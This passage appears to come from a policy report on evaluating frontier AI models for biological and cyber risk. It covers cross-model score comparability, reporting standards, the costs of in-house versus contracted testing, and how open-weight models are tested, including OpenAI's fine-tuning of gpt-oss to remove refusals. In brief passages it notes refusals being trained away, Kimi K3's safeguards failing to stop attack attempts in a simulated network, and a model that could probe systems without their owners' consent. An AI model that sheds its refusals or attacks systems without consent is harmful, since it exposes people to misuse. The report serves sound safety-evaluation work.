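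Anthropic still compares models with the experts' average of 22.1% on the VCT, but its best models passed that score in 2025, so the comparison no longer distinguishes a new model from its predecessor. Ho and Berg noted that a low score on a biological benchmark is good evidence that a model adds little risk, whereas a high score is highly ambiguous. The VCT is therefore now of little use for showing that a frontier model is low-risk. Testers can still use it to spot a sudden jump, or to detect a fault in their set-up if a new model scores far below an older one.

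SecureBio has a harder, 96-question test of very rare biological knowledge. Moving to a harder test starts a new series of scores, so evaluators have to run both tests on several of the same models. Otherwise they can't tell whether an unexpected result comes from the model or the test.

### Linking one panel to the next

Keeping questions fixed does not help much with CB-2, because the decision depends mostly on expert and non-expert red teaming, as MCNAIR found. A developer can still compare the judgments of different panels if it prepares before the next model arrives.

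Comparable assessments first need a bank of questions that nobody publishes or uses for training. Testers could put some questions to every model and hold others back. If a new model did much better on the old questions than on equally difficult unused ones, the old ones had probably leaked. In one case reported by The Next Web, Mythos 5's review of a draft section of Anthropic's August risk report described repeated failures of a mechanism for keeping data out of training and the leak of some tests into the training data.

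The developer archives the full transcript of each expert's session, along with the scores, the model version and a record of which safeguards were active. Each new panel scores a sample of old transcripts mixed in with the new ones, without knowing which model produced each transcript or what scores earlier panels gave.

Suppose the old panel gave the old model an average of 5.0 out of 10, and a new panel gives the new model 6.2. The apparent rise is 1.2. But the new panel also scores the archived transcripts 0.7 points higher than the old panel did. The answers in those transcripts have not changed, so the extra 0.7 comes from more generous marking. The real rise is

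(6.2 − 5.0) − 0.7 = 0.5.

The correction is only an estimate. If the difference between the panels varies from one transcript to another with a standard deviation of 1.0, rescoring 20 transcripts would measure the 0.7 average difference to within about 0.45, a margin almost as large as the real rise. With 80 transcripts, the margin would be about half as wide. The archive should also include strong and weak answers, because a new panel might score the strong ones more generously and the weak ones more harshly.

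Rescoring corrects for harsh or generous marking, but not for how well the experts questioned the model, because the better answers a skilled questioner gets are already in the transcript. The developer can correct for this by bringing back some members of the old panel. Anthropic already does some of this. Several experts tested both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and two of them gave the same scenario a higher feasibility score with the newer model. A Deloitte panel similarly judged Mythos 5 more capable overall than Mythos Preview.

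Returning experts get better at using language models with practice, so they may credit a new model with an improvement that is partly their own. The developer can check for this by having them test the old and new models in the same week, in random order. If the old model scores higher than it did in the earlier assessment, the developer can subtract that rise from the new model's apparent gain.

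Rerunning old models is easiest for automated tests. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic found errors in how the test software had handled Opus 4.8's tool use, and it published revised scores. When Anthropic added new measures to a test on designing RNA sequences, they separated recent models better but ranked them differently, so it published both sets of measures and kept its benchmarks tied to the old ones. Outside testers can rerun a model only if the developer has kept the exact version they used, including any reduced-safeguard version.

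Uplift trials are too expensive to repeat with every old model. Developers can instead recruit an internet-only control group in the same way for each trial and compare how much each model's users outperformed their own control group. Anthropic had separate control groups for its virology-protocol trials with Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, but these groups had only 11 and six people, so a comparison of the two trials would be rough.

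### What developers should report

A later team can repeat or correct a test only if it knows how the earlier team ran it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting how tests were run. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and arrived at 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Examples of what to report |
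|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The threat model, results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and a sample question with its answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, the grading method, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, active safeguards, and methods for bringing out its ability |
| Model performance | Average or best scores, number of runs, uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
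| Baseline | Who the human participants were, how they worked and how they scored, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | Evidence that would have changed the conclusion, expected future performance, time for review before release, and disagreements |

If a detail is too hazardous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and including a statement from that party in the report. A later assessor could then confirm that two tests used the same elicitation, even if the public could not see the prompts.

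STREAM covers how developers report a test, but not the quality of the test itself. The first version applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks, with some preliminary guidance on uplift studies. It does not cover expert red teaming, where comparisons between models are hardest. Developers could easily extend much of STREAM to red teaming by reporting who was on each panel, how many members had served before, and how the panel scored any archived transcripts.

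Reed and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on STREAM, applied it to spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they summarised, 16 were met at least partially by one or more reports, including eight that were met fully. No report met the other seven, even partially. Missing items included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a concrete description of what evidence would have led the developer to a different conclusion.

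Developers can also report different details for the same test. All three used some version of the VCT, but Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals without the human baseline, while Anthropic and OpenAI reported the baseline without the intervals. No single report gave readers both of the details they needed to interpret its score.

The comparison fairly records what was missing in 2025, but the companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues thought reporting had improved over time. Anthropic's 2026 system cards give numbers of attempts, time limits and token budgets for several tests, but still refer readers to earlier cards for details of the virology tests.

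### Who should keep the record

An in-house team is the best choice for storing old models and rerunning tests because it has the logs and computing systems. Anthropic's staff found the context bug and the tool errors themselves. An outsider who saw only final scores could easily have mistaken either fault for a change in the model's ability.

A permanent team can also keep an outdated test because everyone knows how to run it. By May Anthropic knew that the scorer for its test of evading DNA-order checks had wrongly penalised Mythos Preview, but it chose to develop better tests for novel weapons instead of repairing this one. It still reported results from the old test for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos Preview had succeeded on 0 of the ten targets, Opus 4.8 on 7, Mythos 5 on 2 and Mythos 5.1 on 1. Anthropic did not use the test to decide thresholds, but these scores reveal very little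 about the trend from one model to the next.

Old rubrics can go wrong more gradually. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one long virology task, below both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, partly because it gave shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned points. Anthropic did not think the model's ability had declined. A team that had used the rubric for years might explain away such results out of habit instead of rewriting the rubric.

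Contractors offer the least continuity unless the developer pays for it. Their staff leave, and another company may buy the firm, as happened to Gryphon. A contract can reduce the disruption by requiring full transcripts and reserving some of the same experts for the next model.

An institutional partner such as SecureBio is the best choice to keep the sealed questions and run the long-term comparison. It can use the same test on several companies' models, and no single developer can change the questions or grading after a bad result. It still needs in-house teams to provide comparable versions of their models, and it may become attached to tests it built. Someone who did not build the test should therefore review it every year to check whether any plausible score would still change a release decision. If none would, SecureBio could run the old test alongside its replacement for two or three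 models and then retire it.

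## When is hiring cheaper than contracting?

A developer that wants to compare results across models has to keep paying people who know the old tests. It can employ them or pay a supplier each time it tests a model. Economists call this a make-or-buy decision, and the theory behind it dates from the 1930s.

### The theory of the firm

Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that companies exist because coordinating work through a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. This helps most when the buyer can't specify its needs in advance, a problem Coase thought mattered more for services than for goods. For example, a developer that employs a virologist can ask for test questions in March and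 a review of a filter in April without negotiating a new contract.

The economist Oliver Williamson turned this idea into predictions about particular transactions. *Transaction-Cost Economics* (Williamson, 1979) classified transactions by how uncertain they are, how often they recur, and how much they depend on investments that would lose their value with another partner. His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009), argued that simple contracts usually work well when the investments are useful to many buyers. As the two sides come to depend on each other, bringing the work inside one company becomes more efficient.

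Hiring can be cheaper than contracting when people gain knowledge on the job that is useful mainly to one developer. Suppose five firms bid to test a developer's safeguards. After a year, only the winner knows the developer's tools and past failures. The developer can no longer replace the winner easily, and the winner cannot sell most of what it has learned to anyone else. If the work then changes in a way the contract did not cover, each side can take advantage of the other. If the developer employed the testers, it could just reassign them.

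In Williamson's theory, employment also weakens incentives. A firm paid for every flaw it finds has more reason to keep looking than an employee on a fixed salary.

By 2006 researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests of transaction cost economics, and the reviews Williamson cites found broad support for it. The least developed part of the theory is frequency, or how often the work recurs. Klein (2006), in *The Treatment of Frequency in Transaction Cost Economics*, found at least three meanings of the term in the literature, not all compatible. One is repeated trade between the same partners, which can make contracts work better because each side has future business to lose. A developer that needs tests every month may therefore do well with a regular supplier. Frequent work favours hiring mainly because it keeps a salaried team busy.

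### Four kinds of assessment work

The case for hiring is strongest for checkpoint testing. A developer may test several versions of each model, and the work depends on the developer's own computing systems. Nobody can specify in advance how to handle a strange result, so a contractor who found one would have to renegotiate or guess.

It is less clear whether hiring is cheaper for building tests. A general virology test is useful to every developer, so a specialist firm can spread the cost over several customers. Sharing the cost matters even more for cyber ranges. The UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range took five months to build, but 12 runs at the median price would cost only about $2,000. A test of one developer's own filters has no other buyer, and its builder needs to know how those filters work, so employees are the better choice.

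A developer can sometimes avoid depending on a particular supplier. Williamson points out that a buyer can redesign a product to need fewer specialised investments, at some loss of performance. An AI developer could give every outside tester the same standard interface, which would make them easier to replace, but the tests might then miss dangers that arise only with the developer's own tools.

Studies with human participants are the work best suited to contracting. Developers run them infrequently, while a contractor can use the same laboratory, volunteer pool and ethics process for many clients. The two sides can also agree on a protocol before the study starts. The developer still has to check the raw data, because a careless supplier can hide mistakes if the contract only requires a finished report.

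Williamson's theory implies that employees should do the final review, because reviewers have to weigh conflicting evidence about one company's model and no contract can specify the right answer. But the theory is about efficiency, and a developer may also have reason to pay for a second, outside review, even when it costs more, because the public doesn't trust the developer's own.

### What prices are public?

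Suppliers' prices are mostly secret. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish what they pay security firms per assessment or individual biologists per hour. Anthropic has not disclosed what it pays Accenture for the embedded evaluators from Faculty. Tom's Guide reported that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, but that commitment covers much more than one contract.

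Pay is easier to estimate. OpenAI advertised its head of Preparedness job in December 2025 at $555,000 a year plus equity, but that is an executive's salary, and most specialists would earn less. The outside reviewers of the evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 estimated that Anthropic's research scientists in machine learning and biology earn about $150 to $250 an hour. That would be $300,000 to $500,000 over a 2,000-hour year.

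At $250 an hour, the 22 hours SecureBio's biologists spent questioning GPT-5.5 would cost $5,500. The rest of an assessment, which includes building and running the tests, securing the results and writing the report, probably costs much more.

METR, an evaluator with fewer than 50 full-time staff, estimates that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. This is a better guide to the cost of running a whole organisation than donors' commitments, which can cover several years and so can't be used to work out a yearly cost per person. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Its contributions for all of 2024 were $13.6 million.

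Project Canary, an earlier collaboration between METR and RAND, is another guide to costs. RAND (2024) announced about $38 million in funding for the two organisations to develop tests for dangerous abilities and run them before models are released. About $17 million was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). That leaves roughly $21 million for RAND, which was to contribute expertise in misuse.

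Smaller grants are closer to the price of a single project. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, lists $200,000 for a six-month task force at Apart Research and $500,000 for a team at FAR.AI. Both grants were for testing whether AI models manipulate people, so they are only a rough guide to the price of a biological or cyber assessment.

Computing and materials can cost as much as people. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant for computing alone in July 2026. A cyber test can also need zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the software's maker. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp said a single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000. His company had been considering a request for a harder version of a popular security test, and would have had to bid against the Russian and North Korean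 governments for zero-days.

One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. This would replace a purchase with in-house work, but the model could also look for weaknesses in systems whose owners had not agreed to a test.

### The break-even number

Let F be the yearly cost of an in-house team, p the price of one contracted assessment, and v the extra cost of each assessment the team does, such as computing. For n assessments a year, the team costs F + vn and contractors cost pn. The two are equal when

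n = F/(p − v).

Suppose an in-house team costs $2.5 million a year, a contracted assessment costs $400,000, and each in-house assessment adds $50,000. These figures are illustrative, although $2.5 million would pay for five specialists at the top of the range above, before benefits and equity. Each assessment done in-house saves $350,000, so the team breaks even at 2,500,000/350,000, or about 7.1 assessments a year. A developer that needs eight or more a year would save money by hiring.

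Anthropic passed that number in 2026, when it released at least nine models: Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. This counts each Mythos model and its Fable counterpart as one release. At the illustrative prices, nine contracted assessments would cost $3.6 million, and an in-house team would cost $2.95 million.

But some releases need less work than others. Anthropic assessed Opus 4.8 without human panels, for example. If only five of the nine releases needed a full assessment and the rest cost almost nothing to check, contractors would cost $2 million and the in-house team $2.75 million. The number of releases is therefore enough to show which option is cheaper only if they all need similar work.

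The result also depends heavily on prices that outsiders do not know. This table keeps v at $50,000 and shows how many assessments a year a developer would need to break even:

| Yearly cost of the team | Contract price $200,000 | Contract price $400,000 | Contract price $800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | 10.0 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| $2.5 million | 16.7 | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| $4 million | 26.7 | 11.4 | 5.3 |

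The simple formula also leaves out the staff a developer needs even if it contracts out every assessment, since someone still has to choose the suppliers and judge their reports. If that person and some support cost $500,000 a year, hiring a full team adds only $2 million, and the break-even number of assessments falls to 5.7.

An in-house team also does other work. If it spends half its time on usage policies and filters that the developer needs anyway, only $1.25 million of its cost goes to assessments, and the break-even number is 3.6. These two adjustments overlap, so applying both could count the same salary twice.

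The formula does not work well for free evaluations, such as METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. METR is a small nonprofit that sets its own priorities, so a developer cannot order as many free evaluations as it wants. Yet at a price of zero, the formula would never favor hiring a team, however many assessments the developer needed.

### Costs outside the formula

Every new contract takes time to negotiate because lawyers have to settle confidentiality, publication and liability. They may have to do so again when the next model needs different access. A longer agreement with an agreed price for each test would spread this work over more tests, but would make it harder for the developer to switch suppliers.

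Developers also have to check a supplier's security before handing over an unreleased model. METR worked with security consultants to investigate the two incidents it disclosed in August (METR, 2026). Small evaluators may need to hire similar help just to meet a developer's requirements, and for-profit firms will probably include the cost in their prices.

The developer's own staff also spend time setting up accounts for outsiders, explaining the model's tools, answering questions and reviewing drafts. Suppose this takes 200 hours for each assessment at $250 an hour, and negotiation and security reviews cost another $50,000. A $400,000 contract then costs $500,000 in total, and the break-even number falls from 7.1 to 5.6.

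Embedded evaluators need more of this support, and the time staff spend talking with them could easily cost more than their desks and laptops. If 20 employees each spent two hours a week with the evaluators, that would add up to about 2,000 hours a year, or one full-time job. Some of those conversations would also help the employees find problems in their own work.

A fee may also leave out the cost of computing, such as the tokens that developers give METR. Axios reported that outside testers often share one capped connection, which stops them from running large tests before a release. A developer that pays $400,000 for an assessment and then limits the testers' computing may save little and get much weaker evidence.

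Hiring is more expensive than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that the same people can do every part of an assessment. The team's yearly cost already includes pay for quiet weeks, but an idle virologist cannot replace a chemical weapons expert, so the developer still has to contract one. If each in-house assessment needs $150,000 of outside help, v rises to $200,000 and the original break-even number rises to 12.5. Anthropic's nine releases would then be too few to justify the team on cost alone.

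A delayed release could cost more than any of these items. If each day of delay cost a developer $1 million in profit, four days would cost as much as ten contracted assessments. The cost of delay favours an in-house team that can start before the model is finished, but outsiders could also start earlier if the developer gave them access during training. Developers seem to have cut testing time instead, which is cheaper but worse. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks.

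Delaying a release can also benefit people outside the company by giving testers time to find a serious danger. The developer receives the revenue from releasing early, while other people would bear most of the harm from a biological attack. A developer that compares only its own costs will therefore tend to spend too little on testing, whether it hires or contracts.

A developer may not be able to hire the team it wants. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR struggles to recruit enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. AI companies can offer equity, but a specialist may need months to leave a job and learn a new company's systems. A developer with a release next month may have to use contractors even if an in-house team would be cheaper over three years.

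## What can smaller and open-weight developers do?

A developer that releases one or two large models a year will rarely have enough testing to keep a team of domain experts busy. On cost alone, it should contract out or share most of the work. But many smaller developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and these need a harder kind of test than models that stay on their developers' servers.

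### What smaller developers publish

A safety framework is a developer's policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the frameworks of 12 companies for the organisation SaferAI, using 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. G42, a smaller company, scored 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind's 20%, though SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. A company that copied the best existing provision for each criterion would score 54%, so a small developer could considerably improve a weak framework without devising new provisions.

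Mistral and Z.ai (Zhipu) promised frameworks at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but neither had published one when Stelling and colleagues did their rating. DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one. All three may still have tested for weapons or hacking without publishing a framework. Publishing one also doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them.

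Public documents also leave it unclear whether Mistral has measured what its main models know about pathogens. In August 2026 it released Shieldstral, a small model that classifies unsafe content, but this safeguard doesn't show whether Mistral has tested its main models. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes Mistral's policy of not discussing its training data, so the company may be equally quiet about tests it has done. The EU's AI Office may know more than the public, because developers covered by the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice send it model reports much like system cards, according to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*.

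Reflection, the developer of Beam, has been more open. Its report on the model shows who worked on the uplift trial and that the sample was small. Any developer could be at least this open by listing each hazard, whether it tested for that hazard, and who did the testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers use model and system cards unevenly and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios, which they would need to do before making such a list.

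### Why open weights change the test

When Anthropic learned that people at its vendors had unauthorised access to its models, it cut them off within 90 minutes. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that after release, determined attackers could retrain such a model to stop refusing requests or to cause harm, and OpenAI could not add protections or revoke access.

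The filters around a hosted model do not come with the weights. The model's tendency to refuse does, but people can train it away. Testers therefore learn little about the worst that someone could do with the model by measuring how often the released version refuses. They have to test the model after modification, so they need engineers who can retrain a large model as well as biologists who can judge its answers.

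Outsiders can test an open-weight model without a contract or the developer's permission. METR published three evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 and marked each "No company involvement". Its work focuses on autonomous abilities rather than weapons. The developers could not veto those reports or stop METR from testing the next release. Because the released weights stay the same, anyone can later repeat a disputed test on the same model.

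Outside testers have to be careful when they compare different setups of a model. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in two setups. The first ran on Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and a filter active. The second ran the released weights on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no filter. The second setup is closer to what an attacker could use, but because both the filter and the reasoning changed, either could explain a difference in results. Outside findings about released weights also come too late to stop the weights from spreading.

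### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI is a large developer, but its release of gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 is the best-documented example of testing an open-weight model after modification. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the method.

OpenAI first trained a version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing. It then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It assumed an attacker with strong machine-learning skills, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

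The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3, an earlier OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, so it judged gpt-oss to be below it too. The extra training hardly improved hacking ability, and no model got through any of five simulated networks, even with hints.

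OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the modified gpt-oss. OpenAI had given only its own model the extra training, which probably made the other models look weaker than they were and overstated how much gpt-oss added.

A larger problem with the argument is that if every developer may release a model slightly more capable than the last one, small steps can add up to an increase that nobody would have accepted all at once. Two of the open models in the comparison, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still testing. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

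Reducing biology-related training data would appeal to small developers if it clearly worked, but OpenAI's attempt did not show a clear benefit. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of this data for gpt-oss, yet the model scored about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and did not have the same reduction. This is only one comparison, and stricter filtering might still help.

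### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before it ran the final experiments. The reviewers saw a draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run on o4-mini, and had a one-hour question session with OpenAI's researchers. According to METR (2025), OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

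The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. It added training data on faulty protocols to make the modified model a stronger test case, and switched to the current version of a virology test. It also added a test of protocol errors that models could not have seen in training, using procedures that scientists had used and wrote up for the test. In the reports, OpenAI began to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability. It declined to drop an older protocol test that a reviewer thought unrealistic, because nothing else measured the same skill.

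METR's main complaint was that OpenAI did not tell it what result would have made gpt-oss a High-capability model. When METR asked, OpenAI first described a holistic process, then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. So the reviewers could judge whether OpenAI had attacked its own model hard enough, but not whether the result should have stopped the release. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and at OpenAI's request it removed one reference to an earlier draft from its published account. METR says this did not change its conclusions.

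A small developer could have a few experts review its test plan at little cost. They can read the plan in days, and their advice is most useful before the developer has used its computing budget.

### Government tests of Chinese models

Governments have begun to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK have both tested Chinese models.

| Model | Tester and date | Finding |
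|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | CAISI, after the model's release in November 2025 | Behind leading US models; a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, April 2026 | About eight months behind the leading US models |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Reached step 17 of 32 in a simulated attack, on average; the best US models reached 28.5 |
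| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Comparison in the July 2026 test | Reached step 11 |

CAISI (2026) ran the published weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model had performed about as well as US models that were two months old. On CAISI's tests, which were fixed in advance and included some that are not public, it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

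The eight-month figure is an average over five fields, and the gap varied widely between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of a set of hacking problems, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two models scored 90% and 96%, respectively, on a set of difficult science questions. Those questions do not measure help with weapons, and nearly perfect scores can hide a gap. Even so, the average is not enough to conclude that open models are eight months behind in biology.

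Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested the next day that the American lead might have collapsed. The results in UK AISI / CAISI (2026), published on 23 July, showed that a large gap remained in hacking. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, while the best models managed it on 20. It did complete the simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack. Four closed models had already completed that network, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts.

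The institutes ran only a limited set of hacking tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and they did not estimate its lag in months. The Decoder reports an earlier AISI estimate that open models trailed by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. A developer of closed models can treat that lag as roughly the time before someone can download a model with similar hacking ability and no filter around it.

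### Options for a small developer

A small developer has several ways to avoid building a full assessment team, but each one still needs some expertise inside the company.

| Option | Expertise still needed inside |
|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | An engineer who can bring out the model's full ability; a biologist and a security specialist, perhaps part-time, to interpret the scores |
| Shared evaluator | Someone who can agree the threat model, supply a modified version securely and judge the report |
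| Government institute | An engineer to arrange access, and a specialist who can act on the findings |
| Results for a similar model | An engineer who can show that the models are alike, and a domain expert to check what new training data or tools add |
| Staged release | People to monitor use, and a manager with the authority to withhold the weights |

Public benchmarks are the cheapest place to start, but the developer of an open-weight model has to run them on a modified version. This may not require OpenAI's budget, because most of the improvement in the biology version of gpt-oss came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. Testing a non-refusing version with browsing should reveal much of the danger, though not what a well-funded attacker could add. High benchmark scores alone will not settle whether the model is dangerous.

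A shared evaluator suits the more expensive work. Suppose five developers each release two models a year and share a $2.5 million team, with $50,000 of extra cost for each assessment. Each assessment then costs $300,000, less than the $400,000 assumed for a contract in the earlier break-even example. The evaluator could also maintain one secure system for retraining and testing open models, which no member would use often enough to justify having its own. The developers would have to trust the evaluator with unreleased models while it worked for their rivals, and its mistakes would affect all of them.

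Government institutes run these tests for free and have skills that few small companies can hire. But they choose which models to test, and they are likely to choose the most capable. None of the government tests described here measured help with biological weapons, so a developer without its own biologist may get a thorough report on hacking and still not know whether its model could help someone make such a weapon.

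It makes most sense for a developer to rely on results for a similar model when it has made a small change to a model that somebody has already assessed. This becomes risky when the change adds specialist knowledge. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss and releases the new weights, a case that OpenAI had left out of its threat model. Such a company cannot rely on OpenAI's results, and it may be the only one in a position to notice the problem. A developer that wants to compare its own model with OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss would have to repeat OpenAI's retraining, because OpenAI kept those weights private.

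A staged release gives everyone more time to test a model before its weights are public. Mistral put Mistral Large 4 into public preview on 6 October 2026 and said that open weights were "coming soon". During a preview, the developer can still change the filters, block users or cancel the release of the weights. Moonshot's schedule for Kimi K3 left only seven weekdays between the first release and the date for the weights, about a third of the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend even for low-risk models. The institutes published their results with one weekday left, not counting the day of publication. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights. A preview is most useful if the developer gives testers the weights privately at the start and decides in advance which findings would stop the public release.

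### What relief the EU code offers

Many small developers fall outside the safety chapter of the EU's code, which the European Commission says concerns only the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. The AI Act presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations, whatever the size of the company. Open weights do not exempt a model in this group. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* exempted open-source models only from transparency duties, and only if they posed no systemic risk.

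The code allows small and medium-sized companies that fall under the chapter to comply in simpler ways, and may exempt them from some reporting. They can also ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluations. This support would help most if it included introductions to evaluators or money for testing, because simpler compliance does not give a company access to experts such as virologists. METR (2025) has published what looks like a template safety framework based on the code, in English, French and Chinese. The template has a section on qualified evaluation teams, but a small developer would still have to find a team or share one.
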